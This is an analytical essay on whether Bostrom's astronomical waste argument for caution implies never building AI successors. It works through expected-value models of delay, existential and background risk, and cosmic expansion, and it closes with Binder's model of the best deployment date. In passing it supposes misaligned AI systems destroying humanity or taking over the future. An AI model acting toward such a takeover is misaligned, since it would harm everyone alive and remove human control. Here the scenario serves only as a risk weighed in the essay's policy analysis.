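# Does the astronomical-stakes case for caution imply never building AI successors?

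## The argument for caution and why it seems never to end

The astronomical waste argument comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared what we lose by reaching a great future late with what we lose by never reaching it. On his figures, cutting existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or ruins its prospects for good) by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. People who want to slow down AI often use this comparison, but it leads to a puzzle. If another year of safety research always makes advanced AI a little less dangerous, and a little less danger is always worth far more than a year, then it is never the right year to build it.

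AI successors are AI systems that would replace humanity as the main influence on the future, and perhaps as its main inhabitants. Narrow systems, such as programs that read mammograms, do not qualify. The usual candidates are superintelligences, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as intellects that vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field. But a superintelligence that remained a tool under human control would not be a successor. Humanity could hand over the future willingly or lose it by force.

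### Arriving late and never arriving

Bostrom began with the observation that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support lives worth living, so lives are lost for as long as humanity delays spreading into space. To estimate how many, he assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. With one such computer per star, the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or something like 10²⁹ every second.

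Anyone who doubts that minds could run on computers can use Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ people in total. On that estimate, over ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay.

Taken alone, these figures make speed look more important than anything else. If faster technology brought the colonisation of the supercluster forward by one second, it would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom presented this conclusion in order to overturn it with an expected-value argument.

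The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a hundred people are trapped in a mine. A rescue attempted now has a 90 per cent chance of saving all of them and a 10 per cent chance of killing all of them, so its expected value is 90 lives. Waiting an hour for better equipment would raise the chance of success to 95 per cent, but two people would die in the meantime. The expected value of the later rescue is 0.95 × 98, or about 93 lives. Waiting therefore has the higher expected value, even though two people are certain to die.

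Bostrom saw humanity's position as like that of the rescuers, except that humanity loses far less by waiting. He gave the figure of ten million years without showing his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose, conservatively, that humanity's descendants would have one billion years to use the stars, and that value would build up evenly over that time. A delay of *D* years would then lose *D* billionths of the total value. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would raise the expected value by one per cent of the total. The loss and the gain are equal when *D* is ten million.

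Why "over" ten million? Partly because galaxies have more than one billion years left. There is also a subtler reason, which is that a delay takes nothing away from the futures in which humanity was going to fail anyway. If the chance of success rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the break-even delay is nearly twenty million years. (The region that anything leaving Earth could ever reach also shrinks as space expands, which pushes the price of delay up a little.)

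The result of this sum depends on the ratio between the years of delay and the years available afterwards, because the 10²⁹ lives per second appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel. Someone who thought Bostrom's population estimates were a trillion times too high could still accept his exchange rate, provided that the future would be very long and that value would keep accumulating throughout it.

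The sum depends on a moral view. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so a good life that begins in ten million years counts as much as a good life now. Bostrom pointed out that one can reach his result without being a strict utilitarian. It is enough to add up the value of lives without discounting them for being far in the future, and even these conditions can be relaxed somewhat.

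The result fails on the person-affecting view, taken here to mean that what matters is how people who already exist fare, because nobody alive today can wait ten million years. Bostrom thought that someone with this view would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that existing people will age and die while they wait. More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adopted this perspective and found that it usually favours short delays or none. The puzzle about endless waiting arises on the total view, so we will assume that view until we question its premises.

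### What counts as failure

In 2003 Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living and called this a weak assumption. It is a stronger assumption for machines than for human descendants.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gave the standard definition of existential risk: a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or will permanently lose most of its potential to develop in a desirable way. The second half covers cases where humanity survives, or leaves powerful descendants, and still loses nearly everything. In one of Bostrom's examples, machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence, but the machines have no consciousness. Such a world might be immensely rich and capable, but there would arguably be no one to enjoy the wealth. In a milder version, the minds are conscious but far less happy than they could have been.

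An attempt to create AI successors can fail by wiping out humanity and leaving nothing of value behind, or by producing successors that flourish by every outward measure but whose lives have no worth. The survival of *Homo sapiens* is a separate matter. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life and allowed that a transformation that ended the biological species might be very desirable.

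Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases an objection on this point. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that did so would presumably go on to build their own civilisation, which could spread through space in humanity's place. Barnett argues that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but not an astronomical loss. The objection depends heavily on whether the machines' lives would have any value. Barnett thinks that doubts about machine consciousness rest on a confusion. Someone less sure of that has to count a takeover by machines whose lives have no value among the ways of losing the future, so Bostrom's arithmetic still applies for them.

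Philosophers of risk also separate dangers by how they depend on time. For AI successors, transition risk is the one-off chance that creating them ends in catastrophe or a worthless future. State risk builds up each year that humanity stays in its present condition. The distinction seems to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which used the term "step risk"; the philosopher Toby Ord later preferred "transition risk". *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry for readers in the effective altruism movement, uses asteroids to illustrate state risk. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it might. A risky transition threatens nobody until it begins, and its danger does not generally grow with the time it takes, so there is no presumption in favour of hurrying it or putting it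 off.

Small yearly risks accumulate. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, illustrates this with a background extinction rate of 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten million. Bostrom's exchange rate applies to a cut in existential risk as a whole, so a delay that lowers the transition risk by one percentage point but adds two points of state risk does more harm than good, however short it is.

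### From delay to never

Bostrom did not argue for waiting forever. In 2003 he had in mind delays that people could realistically bring about, which he put at years or decades. Such delays are so short compared with the lifespan of galaxies that almost any lasting gain in safety outweighs the loss. He called even several million years "brief" in this context in 2013. In a 2026 footnote, he described the original essay as showing that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk, though even a very long delay is finite. He had meant to work out the best timing from that standpoint too, but when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said this part "might never get done".

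Bostrom's claim in the 2003 essay has become a premise in arguments about AI policy. Barnett (2025), in *The standard case for delaying AI*, reconstructed the usual argument in order to attack it. The first premise is Bostrom's claim that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth far more than faster progress. The second is that slowing AI down reduces existential risk by giving researchers and regulators time to make it safer, so delay is right. Barnett pieced this together from conversations and online posts, and conceded that it may not capture what most supporters of delay believe, so it is better evidence of a common line of thought than of anyone's considered position.

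Nothing in those two steps fixes when the delay should end. Once it has run its course, one can go through the same steps again and arrive at another delay. Written out in full, the worry goes like this:

1. A small cut in the risk of losing the future outweighs a long delay in reaching it.
2. At every date, some further cut in that risk is available to those who wait a little longer.
3. So at every date, waiting is better than building AI successors.
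4. So humanity should never build them.

Premise 1 is sound on the total view if one reads it as a claim about an exchange rate. It is easy to read it as something stronger, because Bostrom compressed his result into a maxim, that utilitarians should minimise existential risk, and ranked this as their "priority number one, two, three and four". His 2013 version is a principle named maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. Taken literally, such a rule gives delay no weight whatever, and then any cut in risk, however minute, would justify any wait, however long. The arithmetic behind the rule does give delay a weight. A year costs about a billionth of the future, and a gain in the chance of success smaller than that does not repay it. (There is a different complaint about maxipok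 in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which comes from a research organisation sympathetic to longtermism: that many other ways of improving the future rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value.)

Premise 2 requires that risk never falls to zero and that each further year of waiting removes some of the risk that remains. Bostrom granted the first point, since for all anyone knows a vacuum collapse that started in a remote galaxy is already on its way here. Barnett denies the second, even for the first few years. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. The comparison is weaker for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to fix it, but it shows that premise 2 is a claim about how safety research works, and that it could be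 false.

Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 does not follow, because waiting another year is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of success by a smaller proportion than the proportion of value lost by the delay. But even if waiting a little longer is better than building at once at every date, we still need to examine the inference from "wait at each date" to "wait for ever".

Premise 3 compares building now with building later. Building later is better only because the odds will have improved by then, just as the rescuers' extra hour was worth something only because they then went into the mine. If nobody ever builds, the delay brings no benefit. Someone who followed premise 3 on every date would never build successors, an outcome that none of the comparisons included.

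Postponing, waiting indefinitely and deciding never to build are different policies, though they look identical from year to year. Postponing, as in a pause, means putting off building until a set date or until some condition holds. Waiting indefinitely means setting no date but leaving the question open. Deciding never to build is permanent relinquishment, which closes the question whatever anyone later learns. Premise 3 supports one postponement and then another, and a long enough series of them can last as long as a permanent ban without anyone having chosen a ban. The labels on actual proposals can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

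On the total view, the difference between a long wait and an endless one is enormous. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* contrasts two futures. In one, misaligned AI destroys humanity this century and the value of the future is zero. In the other, humanity is too frightened to develop advanced AI, lives on Earth for another 100,000 years at roughly today's level of welfare, and then dies in a volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, having realised perhaps a billionth of the value that was possible. The essay stipulates that fraction, and its argument depends heavily on the assumption that people could not settle space or protect themselves from natural disasters without advanced AI. If they could, never building successors would lose much less value. But if the assumption is even roughly right, waiting for ever to avoid losing the future loses nearly all of its value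 anyway. Bostrom lists permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, alongside extinction as a class of existential catastrophe.

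## What a year of waiting costs

Waiting one more year loses very little, though waiting forever would lose nearly everything. The case for caution depends on how small the yearly loss is. On the total view, part of that loss comes from galaxies moving out of reach and stars burning without supporting anyone while humanity stays at home. The rest comes from the risk that a war, a plague or an asteroid could destroy humanity's future during that year. This risk accounts for much more of the loss, although most popular discussions of astronomical waste focus on the galaxies and stars.

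### Galaxies moving out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group. Beyond it, the space between groups of galaxies is expanding. A spacecraft bound for a distant galaxy therefore has to cross the gap that existed when it left, plus the space that opens up on the way. Because the expansion is accelerating, even light can't reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. If the expansion were slowing down, a fast enough craft would eventually reach them.

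That distance is about 16.5 billion light years, according to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He named the region inside it the affectable universe because nothing anyone on Earth does from now on can affect anything outside it. The region holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe. Its edge is called the event horizon, and cosmologists usually give its position as a redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched the light from objects there. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio, 2018) puts it at a redshift of 1.87, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at about 1.8, the same as Ord's figure.

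Each year the radius of this region shrinks by about one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the region loses about three parts in 16.5 billion of its volume, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in five billion. This amounts to three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, a hundred million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years only the Local Group would be left. The speed of the spacecraft hardly affects these proportions, provided that it is more than about 2 per cent of the speed of light, but slower craft could reach far less in total. At a tenth of light speed, they could reach only a thousandth of the matter they could reach near light speed.

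The expansion of the universe puts three galaxies out of reach each year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, warned against drawing from this "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the share of humanity's potential that is lost. The absolute numbers cancel, as they do with Bostrom's population figures. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the one part in five billion lost to expansion.

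When success is already likely, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of failure by more than one in five billion. At even odds, half that reduction is enough. Cosmic expansion takes about 50 million years to put 1 per cent of the affectable universe out of reach, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, or about 100 million at even odds. (Bostrom's figure in 2003 was ten million.) Ord points out that a year's delay would also be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieved in each galaxy by one part in five billion.

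This calculation attributes the whole loss to the delay, which is right only if nobody sets out for other galaxies until AI successors exist. If humans could launch spacecraft themselves, postponing successors would lose fewer galaxies, or none.

It also assumes that dark energy, the unknown component of the universe that drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *ΛCDM* (2025), a discussion of the standard cosmological model, reports evidence at three to four sigma that the density varies. The evidence combines other observations with data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has mapped more than 20 million galaxies. Chance alone would rarely produce a signal that strong. But in the best-fitting curve, dark energy appears suddenly and then fades away, with humanity living just afterwards, and this coincidence is one reason to distrust the formula behind the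 curve.

Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a different, simple model to the data and found a 93.8 per cent probability, given the model's assumptions, that the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe in which dark energy is constant on average but matter is lumpy, and placed 20 imaginary observers in it. One observer measured values consistent with DESI's. Dark energy could therefore still be constant, though the simulation suggests that an observer would have to be somewhat unlucky to get such a misleading result.

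If dark energy weakens and the acceleration of cosmic expansion fades, galaxies stay within reach for longer and a year's delay loses less. If the universe eventually collapses, a year's delay loses roughly one year out of all those remaining, which is a larger share than one in five billion only if the collapse comes within five billion years. The same is true if dark energy grows stronger and eventually tears even atoms apart, a possibility Ord also describes.

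### Burning stars and rival civilisations

Ćirković estimated the loss from unused starlight before Bostrom did, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an essay that first appeared in a shorter version in 2002. He calculated how much information processing the light escaping from the Local Supercluster could have powered, then divided the result by the complexity of a human being. This gave a loss of 5 × 10⁴⁶ potential human lifetimes for each century of delay. Ćirković took this as a reason to start colonising space early. He thought that existential risk strengthened the case, since a civilisation confined to a small region is easier to destroy.

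His number is enormous because the supercluster is enormous, but the loss is a modest proportion of the total. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year it gives off about one ten-billionth of its total light. If starlight were the only usable energy, and most stars were like the Sun, the wasted light would add a loss about half as large as the one from cosmic expansion.

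But starlight is probably a small part of what an advanced civilisation could use. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a typical star turns less than 0.07 per cent of its mass into radiation over its life. The rest remains as matter. Ord mentions one way to use this matter, which is to let it fall towards a black hole. This converts 5.7 per cent of its mass into light. A civilisation that could use the whole mass of a star would lose less than one part in ten trillion by wasting a year of starlight.

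It is harder to estimate how much humanity would lose to other civilisations by waiting a year. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled civilisations that start far apart and spread as fast as they can until they meet. He found that almost any plausible sighting of one would mean that humanity's own expansion would be cut short at a shared border. Seeing none is only limited reassurance, because the light from an expanding civilisation travels not much faster than the civilisation itself. In an example of Ord's, one that spreads at half the speed of light stays invisible from Earth until it has come half the way here.

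As an illustration, suppose that rivals surround us and that, if humanity's descendants left today, the two sides would meet a billion light years out, each travelling at close to the speed of light. Leaving a year later would move the meeting point half a light year closer to home. Ignoring the expansion of space, that would remove about 1.5 billionths of humanity's territory, seven or eight times the share that expansion takes. Reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify about seven million years of delay. On the total view, territory that goes to someone else need not be a loss. If the rivals fill it with good lives, those lives count for as much as ours would have. Being late loses only the difference in value between what they would make of the space and what humanity's successors would have made of it.

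### Gathering early and using late

According to one argument, the best time to use all these resources is more than a trillion years away. If so, delaying the start by a few million years might seem to lose nothing.

The argument comes from Sandberg and colleagues, who wanted to explain why we see no aliens. They suggested that the aliens may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. The coldest natural place to send that heat will be the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and a given amount of energy would then erase about 10³⁰ times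 as many bits as it does today. A civilisation that wanted to run as many minds as possible would save its energy until then. Without the floor, there would always be a reason to save the energy a little longer, and the civilisation would never use any.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong for a universe like ours. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer's memory and into something else, which need not be the background radiation. An engine running between two objects at different temperatures can clear the memory by pushing its disorder into the cooler object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the two objects were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full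 of matter that is out of equilibrium in this way, so a civilisation can compute now without giving up anything later. It would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it all to equilibrium.

Sandberg had confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, so the dispute was not a misunderstanding. The objection looks strong. Sandberg and colleagues had themselves noted that a naturally occurring store of order could be used for erasures in place of energy, and Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that such stores are everywhere.

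Which side is right hardly matters for the timing of AI successors, because both sides think a civilisation should acquire resources early, though they disagree about when to use them. The aliens in the original proposal expand first and sleep afterwards. Bennett and colleagues think the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, since even inert material could trap radiation for later use. Postponing AI successors delays this expansion, so on either view the galaxies that move out of reach in the meantime are a loss.

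The loss from a year of waiting could be much smaller than Ord's figure. Sandberg and colleagues observe that distant parts of a civilisation will eventually lose contact with one another permanently. If what is valuable depends on contact, as shared knowledge might, there is little point in spreading far beyond one supercluster, and most of the galaxies that humanity loses each year would have been worth little to it. But if happy lives are valuable wherever they are, as the total view holds, losing contact does not reduce the value of those galaxies.

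### The danger of staying as we are

The losses discussed so far involve only a tiny fraction of the future. State risk threatens all of it, so even a small yearly rate means a large expected loss.

The best-known estimates of existential risk are Ord's, from *The Precipice*, which he discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *#72*, 2020). He put the total risk over the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from all natural hazards together at about one in 10,000.

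We have to subtract the AI risk from Ord's total before using it to estimate the risk of waiting. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a system more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 per cent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. That is mostly transition risk, which a delay is supposed to reduce. Subtracting one in ten from one in six leaves one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent a century, nearly all of it from human activity. Spread evenly, that is about one in 1,500 a year, or about two-thirds of Binder's illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent. Natural risks contribute about one in a million a year.

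Each year of delay loses about 5,000 times as much to natural risk as to the expansion of the universe, and more than three million times as much to human-made risk, using Ord's figure. If success is otherwise likely, a cut of one percentage point in transition risk is worth 50 million years of delay when expansion is the only loss counted. Including natural risk reduces that to about 10,000 years, and including human-made risk as well reduces it to about 15 years.

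There is a good argument for the estimate of natural extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord thinks this survival record alone supports a figure of less than one in 2,000 per century. The record reflects undiscovered hazards as well as familiar ones.

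Nothing similar exists for human-made risk. Humanity has had the means to destroy itself for less than one of those 2,000 centuries, and the estimates are one philosopher's judgement. Ord does give reasons for them. For example, natural diseases evolve to spread and kill their hosts only as far as that helps them spread, whereas someone who engineers a disease may want mass death. But such reasons support a ranking of dangers better than they support a particular number. In the interview Ord allowed for people who put the total at only 1 per cent a century. On that view state risk is at most one in 10,000 a year, and a percentage point of safety is worth at least a century of delay.

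So the estimated loss from a year of waiting could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison with cosmic expansion is much more reliable. Even if Ord's estimate of human-made risk were a hundred times too high, the risk would still outweigh the loss of galaxies by a factor of about 30,000.

It is also uncertain how much of this risk AI successors would remove. A year of state risk counts against waiting only to the extent that building successors would have reduced it. Successors would plausibly reduce the risk from natural hazards, since a civilisation spread over many planets would survive an asteroid hitting one of them. It is less clear whether they would prevent war and engineered plagues, or continue the same conflicts with better weapons.

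The annual risk may also change during the wait. On Wiblin and colleagues' podcast, Ord also said that a period as dangerous as this one could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or bring the risks down. A thousand-year delay looks reckless at a risk of one in 1,500 a year, but it would sacrifice only about a tenth of a per cent of the future if nothing but natural risk remained. People who favour a very long wait therefore have a strong reason to reduce risks unrelated to AI.

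### Moving the whole future back

If we set aside the shrinking universe and the danger of dying out in the meantime, whether it is worse for the same future to happen a year later depends on what eventually ends that future. The delay naturally seems worse, because a year of flourishing seems to be lost. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a way to check whether it is.

Ord draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and the value humanity achieves per year on the vertical axis. The curve starts today at height *v*₀ and ends at some date *T* at height *v*ₜ. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Calculating the value this way requires that value can be added up across years, and Ord also gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. Both assumptions hold on the total view.

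Ord uses the graph mainly to study speeding progress up, but he notes that a delay is the same change in reverse. A delay of *D* years inserts *D* extra years at today's level and shifts everything else to the right. The extra years add an area of about *v*₀ × *D*. If the end date stays where it was, the last *D* years of the original future no longer fit. They were worth about *v*ₜ × *D*, provided that value was not changing quickly near the end. The total cost is therefore

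cost of delay ≈ (*v*ₜ − *v*₀) × *D*

Suppose the present is worth one unit a year, and the future climbs quickly to a million units a year and stays there for a billion years. A one-year delay then loses 999,999 units out of about 10¹⁵, or one billionth of the total. Bostrom's original comparison was based on the same rate.

Delay matters much less than risk in that comparison because the length of the future doesn't appear in the formula. A year's delay loses the same number of units whether the plateau lasts a million years or a billion, while the value of a better chance of survival grows in proportion to that length. Ord calculates that if the future lasts a million years, moving progress by one year matters about as much as changing the chance of survival by one in a million.

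When a change affects only the period of growth, Ord replaces the final value, *v*ₜ, with the value at the peak, and says that this was the case Bostrom had in mind. A delay at the start shortens the time between humanity's rise and the stars' decline, because the stars die on the same date regardless, so the missing year comes from the peak. If civilisation fades as the stars go out, its final years might be worth very little, and using *v*ₜ would make the loss from delay look close to zero.

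All of this assumes that nature fixes the end date, but the end might instead depend on humanity's own progress. Suppose civilisation will destroy itself with some invention a thousand years after it reaches the stars. If it reaches them a year later, it also makes the invention a year later. It still gets its full thousand years among the stars, so no later value is lost. The only change is one more year at today's level, which on this measure adds *v*₀ × *D* as long as life today is worth having.

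That gain is tiny compared with the rest of the future, but it matters that the loss disappears. Much of the intuitive case for hurrying, in which each year of delay means one less year of the future at its best, requires a fixed end date. Stars burning out or the universe collapsing would set a fixed date, but self-destruction by a technology that arrives at a certain stage of development would not.

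Ord cautions that the graph compares two definite histories and leaves out probabilities. If moving faster lets humanity skip a year of danger altogether, as with state risk from asteroids or nuclear arsenals, rather than meet the same danger a year sooner, then speed is valuable again even if the end date moves. The formula also leaves out cosmic expansion, since losing a galaxy lowers the curve for the whole of the future instead of shifting it in time. Someone who expects humanity to bring about its own end can therefore ignore the missing year at the peak, but must still count a loss of one part in five billion for the galaxies and, on Ord's estimates, roughly one in 1,500 for the danger.

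## When another year of waiting stops paying

Let *h* be the fraction of the future's expected value lost in a year of waiting, whether from the risk of extinction, galaxies moving out of reach, or both. The benefit of waiting is the reduction in transition risk from a year of safety research. Binder built the 2021 model of AI deployment risk to compare the two, and it gives a date on which waiting should end.

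### The marginal rule

Binder supposed that humanity can build a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what its makers would have wanted, humanity achieves its full potential; otherwise, humanity dies out. Until someone builds the system, humanity faces a background level of state risk. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so nothing that happens before the outcome matters in itself.

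In Binder's model, the only downside of waiting is background risk, but the model can easily include the loss of reachable galaxies too. On the total view, losing a billionth of them lowers the expected value of the future by the same proportion as a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

Write *r*(*t*) for the transition risk if we build after waiting *t* years. As a share of what a certain success today would be worth, the expected value of building then is

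(1 − *r*(*t*)) × e^(−*ht*)

The first factor is the chance of success. The second is what remains after *t* years of losing a fraction *h* each year. The product grows for as long as waiting raises the first factor by a larger proportion than it lowers the second, and it peaks where the two proportions are equal:

−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) = *h*

Here −*r*′(*t*) is the speed at which risk is falling, so the left side is the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting a little longer. Under this marginal rule, waiting is better than building as long as another year raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than it reduces the value at stake.

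Suppose *h* is 0.1 per cent a year. If next year's research would cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, the chance of success would rise from 90 to 91 per cent, a relative gain of about 1.1 per cent, so waiting is clearly worth it. Later, a year's research might cut the risk only from 1 to 0.95 per cent. That raises the chance of success by about 0.05 per cent, half of *h*, so building is better than waiting another year.

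Bostrom says in a footnote that, by Binder's result, the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, *h*. This rate is the proportional increase in the chance of *success*, which is easy to confuse with the proportional fall in *risk*. Once success is already likely, its chance can rise by only a small proportion, even when research is going well. That is why improvement can fail to keep up with *h* in the second example, although the risk still falls by a twentieth in a year.

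### Why "always a little safer" does not mean "never"

To find the best date, we need to know how risk falls over time. But we can put a limit on the wait if we know only the risk of building today, *r*₀.

Building after *t* years beats building today only if

(1 − *r*(*t*)) × e^(−*ht*) > 1 − *r*₀

Risk can't go below zero, so the left side can't be more than e^(−*ht*). Waiting *t* years can therefore pay only if e^(−*ht*) is greater than 1 − *r*₀, or in other words only if

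*t* < ln(1/(1 − *r*₀)) / *h*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a starting risk of 10 per cent, ln(1/0.9) is about 0.105. With *h* at 0.1 per cent a year, no wait longer than about 105 years can be worth it, however brilliant the research that fills it.

Even if another year of safety research would always reduce the risk a little further, the reductions could never total more than the initial ten percentage points. Eliminating the risk entirely would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 100 per cent, a one-time increase by a factor of about 1.11. But each year of waiting loses another fraction of the future's value, and these losses continue for as long as the waiting does. After enough years, they exceed the most that safety research could gain.

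So in this model the risk can always fall further, but from some date on the reduction is too small to justify another year of waiting. The argument for endless delay treats any further reduction as worth the wait, because it compares the size of the future with the length of a year and leaves out how much risk remains.

A higher starting risk of catastrophe lengthens the limit, but even a very high risk leaves it finite. With *h* again at 0.1 per cent, the limit is about 690 years for a 50 per cent risk and about 4,600 years for a 99 per cent risk.

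Binder drew the stronger conclusion that if the background risk never drops below some fixed level, humanity should eventually build the system no matter how dangerous it is. A constant yearly risk is certain to kill everyone in the end, and any chance of success is better than none. Suppose the system's risk starts at 99 per cent and no amount of work can get it below 90 per cent. With *h* at 0.1 per cent, the model still implies that humanity should take the gamble within 2,300 years, at odds of nine to one against. That is reasonable only if, as Binder assumed, the life humanity leads while it waits has almost no value compared with the future it might reach.

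### How long the best waits are

The starting risk stays at 10 per cent, and *h* takes three values: 0.1 per cent a year, close to Ord's figure for human-made risk; one in a million, for natural hazards alone; and one in five billion, for cosmic expansion alone.

We also need to assume how fast safety research reduces the risk. We use two cases, neither of which is a forecast. In a *steady fall*, risk declines continuously at 10 per cent of its current level a year, so that *r*(*t*) = 0.1 × e^(−*t*/10), and it halves about every seven years. In a *slowing fall*, *r*(*t*) = 0.1/(1 + *t*/10), and the risk halves in the first ten years, takes another twenty to halve again, then another forty, and so on.

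| | *h* = 0.1% a year | *h* = one in a million | *h* = one in five billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait that could ever pay | 105 years | 105,000 years | about 530 million years |
| Best wait, steady fall | 23 years | 92 years | 177 years |
| Best wait, slowing fall | 22 years | 990 years | 70,700 years |
| Best wait, steady fall towards a floor of 5% | 17 years | 86 years | 171 years |

Take the steady fall with *h* at 0.1 per cent. Because risk declines at a tenth of its current level, −*r*′ is 0.1*r*, and the marginal rule becomes

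0.1*r* / (1 − *r*) = 0.001

Solving for *r* gives 0.001/0.101, so the transition risk at which to stop waiting is about 0.99 per cent. The risk falls to that level when 0.1 × e^(−*t*/10) = 0.0099. Then e^(*t*/10) = 10.1, so *t* = 10 × ln 10.1, or about 23 years.

Here is what happens to someone who waits for more or less time than that:

| Years waited | Transition risk | Share left after waiting | Expected value |
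|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 105 | 0.0003% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 36.8% | 36.8% |

If humanity waited 105 years, its AI successors would be almost perfectly safe, but humanity would be no better off than if it had built them at once. It would have exchanged a 10 per cent risk from AI for a 10 per cent risk from everything else. This is an example of the limit described in the previous section.

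Expected value is 6.7 percentage points below its peak if we build at once, 23 years too early, but only about 1.3 points below if we build 23 years too late. Someone who believes these inputs but isn't sure of finding the right year therefore has good reason to err on the late side. This is a respectable argument for caution, and it doesn't require astronomical stakes.

The best wait also depends on how fast research reduces the risk. If risk fell at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, the best wait would be under five years, because most of the risk would soon be gone. If it fell at less than 0.9 per cent a year, we should build immediately, because the first year's research wouldn't make up for the delay. Between those rates, the best wait peaks at about 38 years, when risk falls at roughly 2.5 per cent a year. So slow progress does not by itself call for a long delay. In models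 that count only people now alive, Bostrom also found the longest waits at intermediate rates of progress.

### How quickly the returns diminish

The yearly loss from waiting is five million times smaller in the right column of the first table than in the left. That difference makes the best wait less than eight times longer if risk falls steadily, but about 3,200 times longer if the fall slows over time. Which of these two assumptions we choose hardly affects the best wait in the left column, but changes it by a factor of 400 in the right.

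With a steady fall, each tenfold cut in *h* adds the same 23 years to the wait. With a slowing fall, the wait grows with the square root of 1/*h*, so a hundredfold cut in *h* makes it about ten times longer. The number of future lives cancels out here too, so raising the stakes doesn't lengthen any wait in the table.

People who use the astronomical waste argument to support very long delays are therefore relying on a further assumption, that safety research will keep producing useful results for a very long time at an ever slower pace. If it produces them quickly and then stops, even the tiniest loss from delay means that waiting stops being worthwhile within a couple of centuries.

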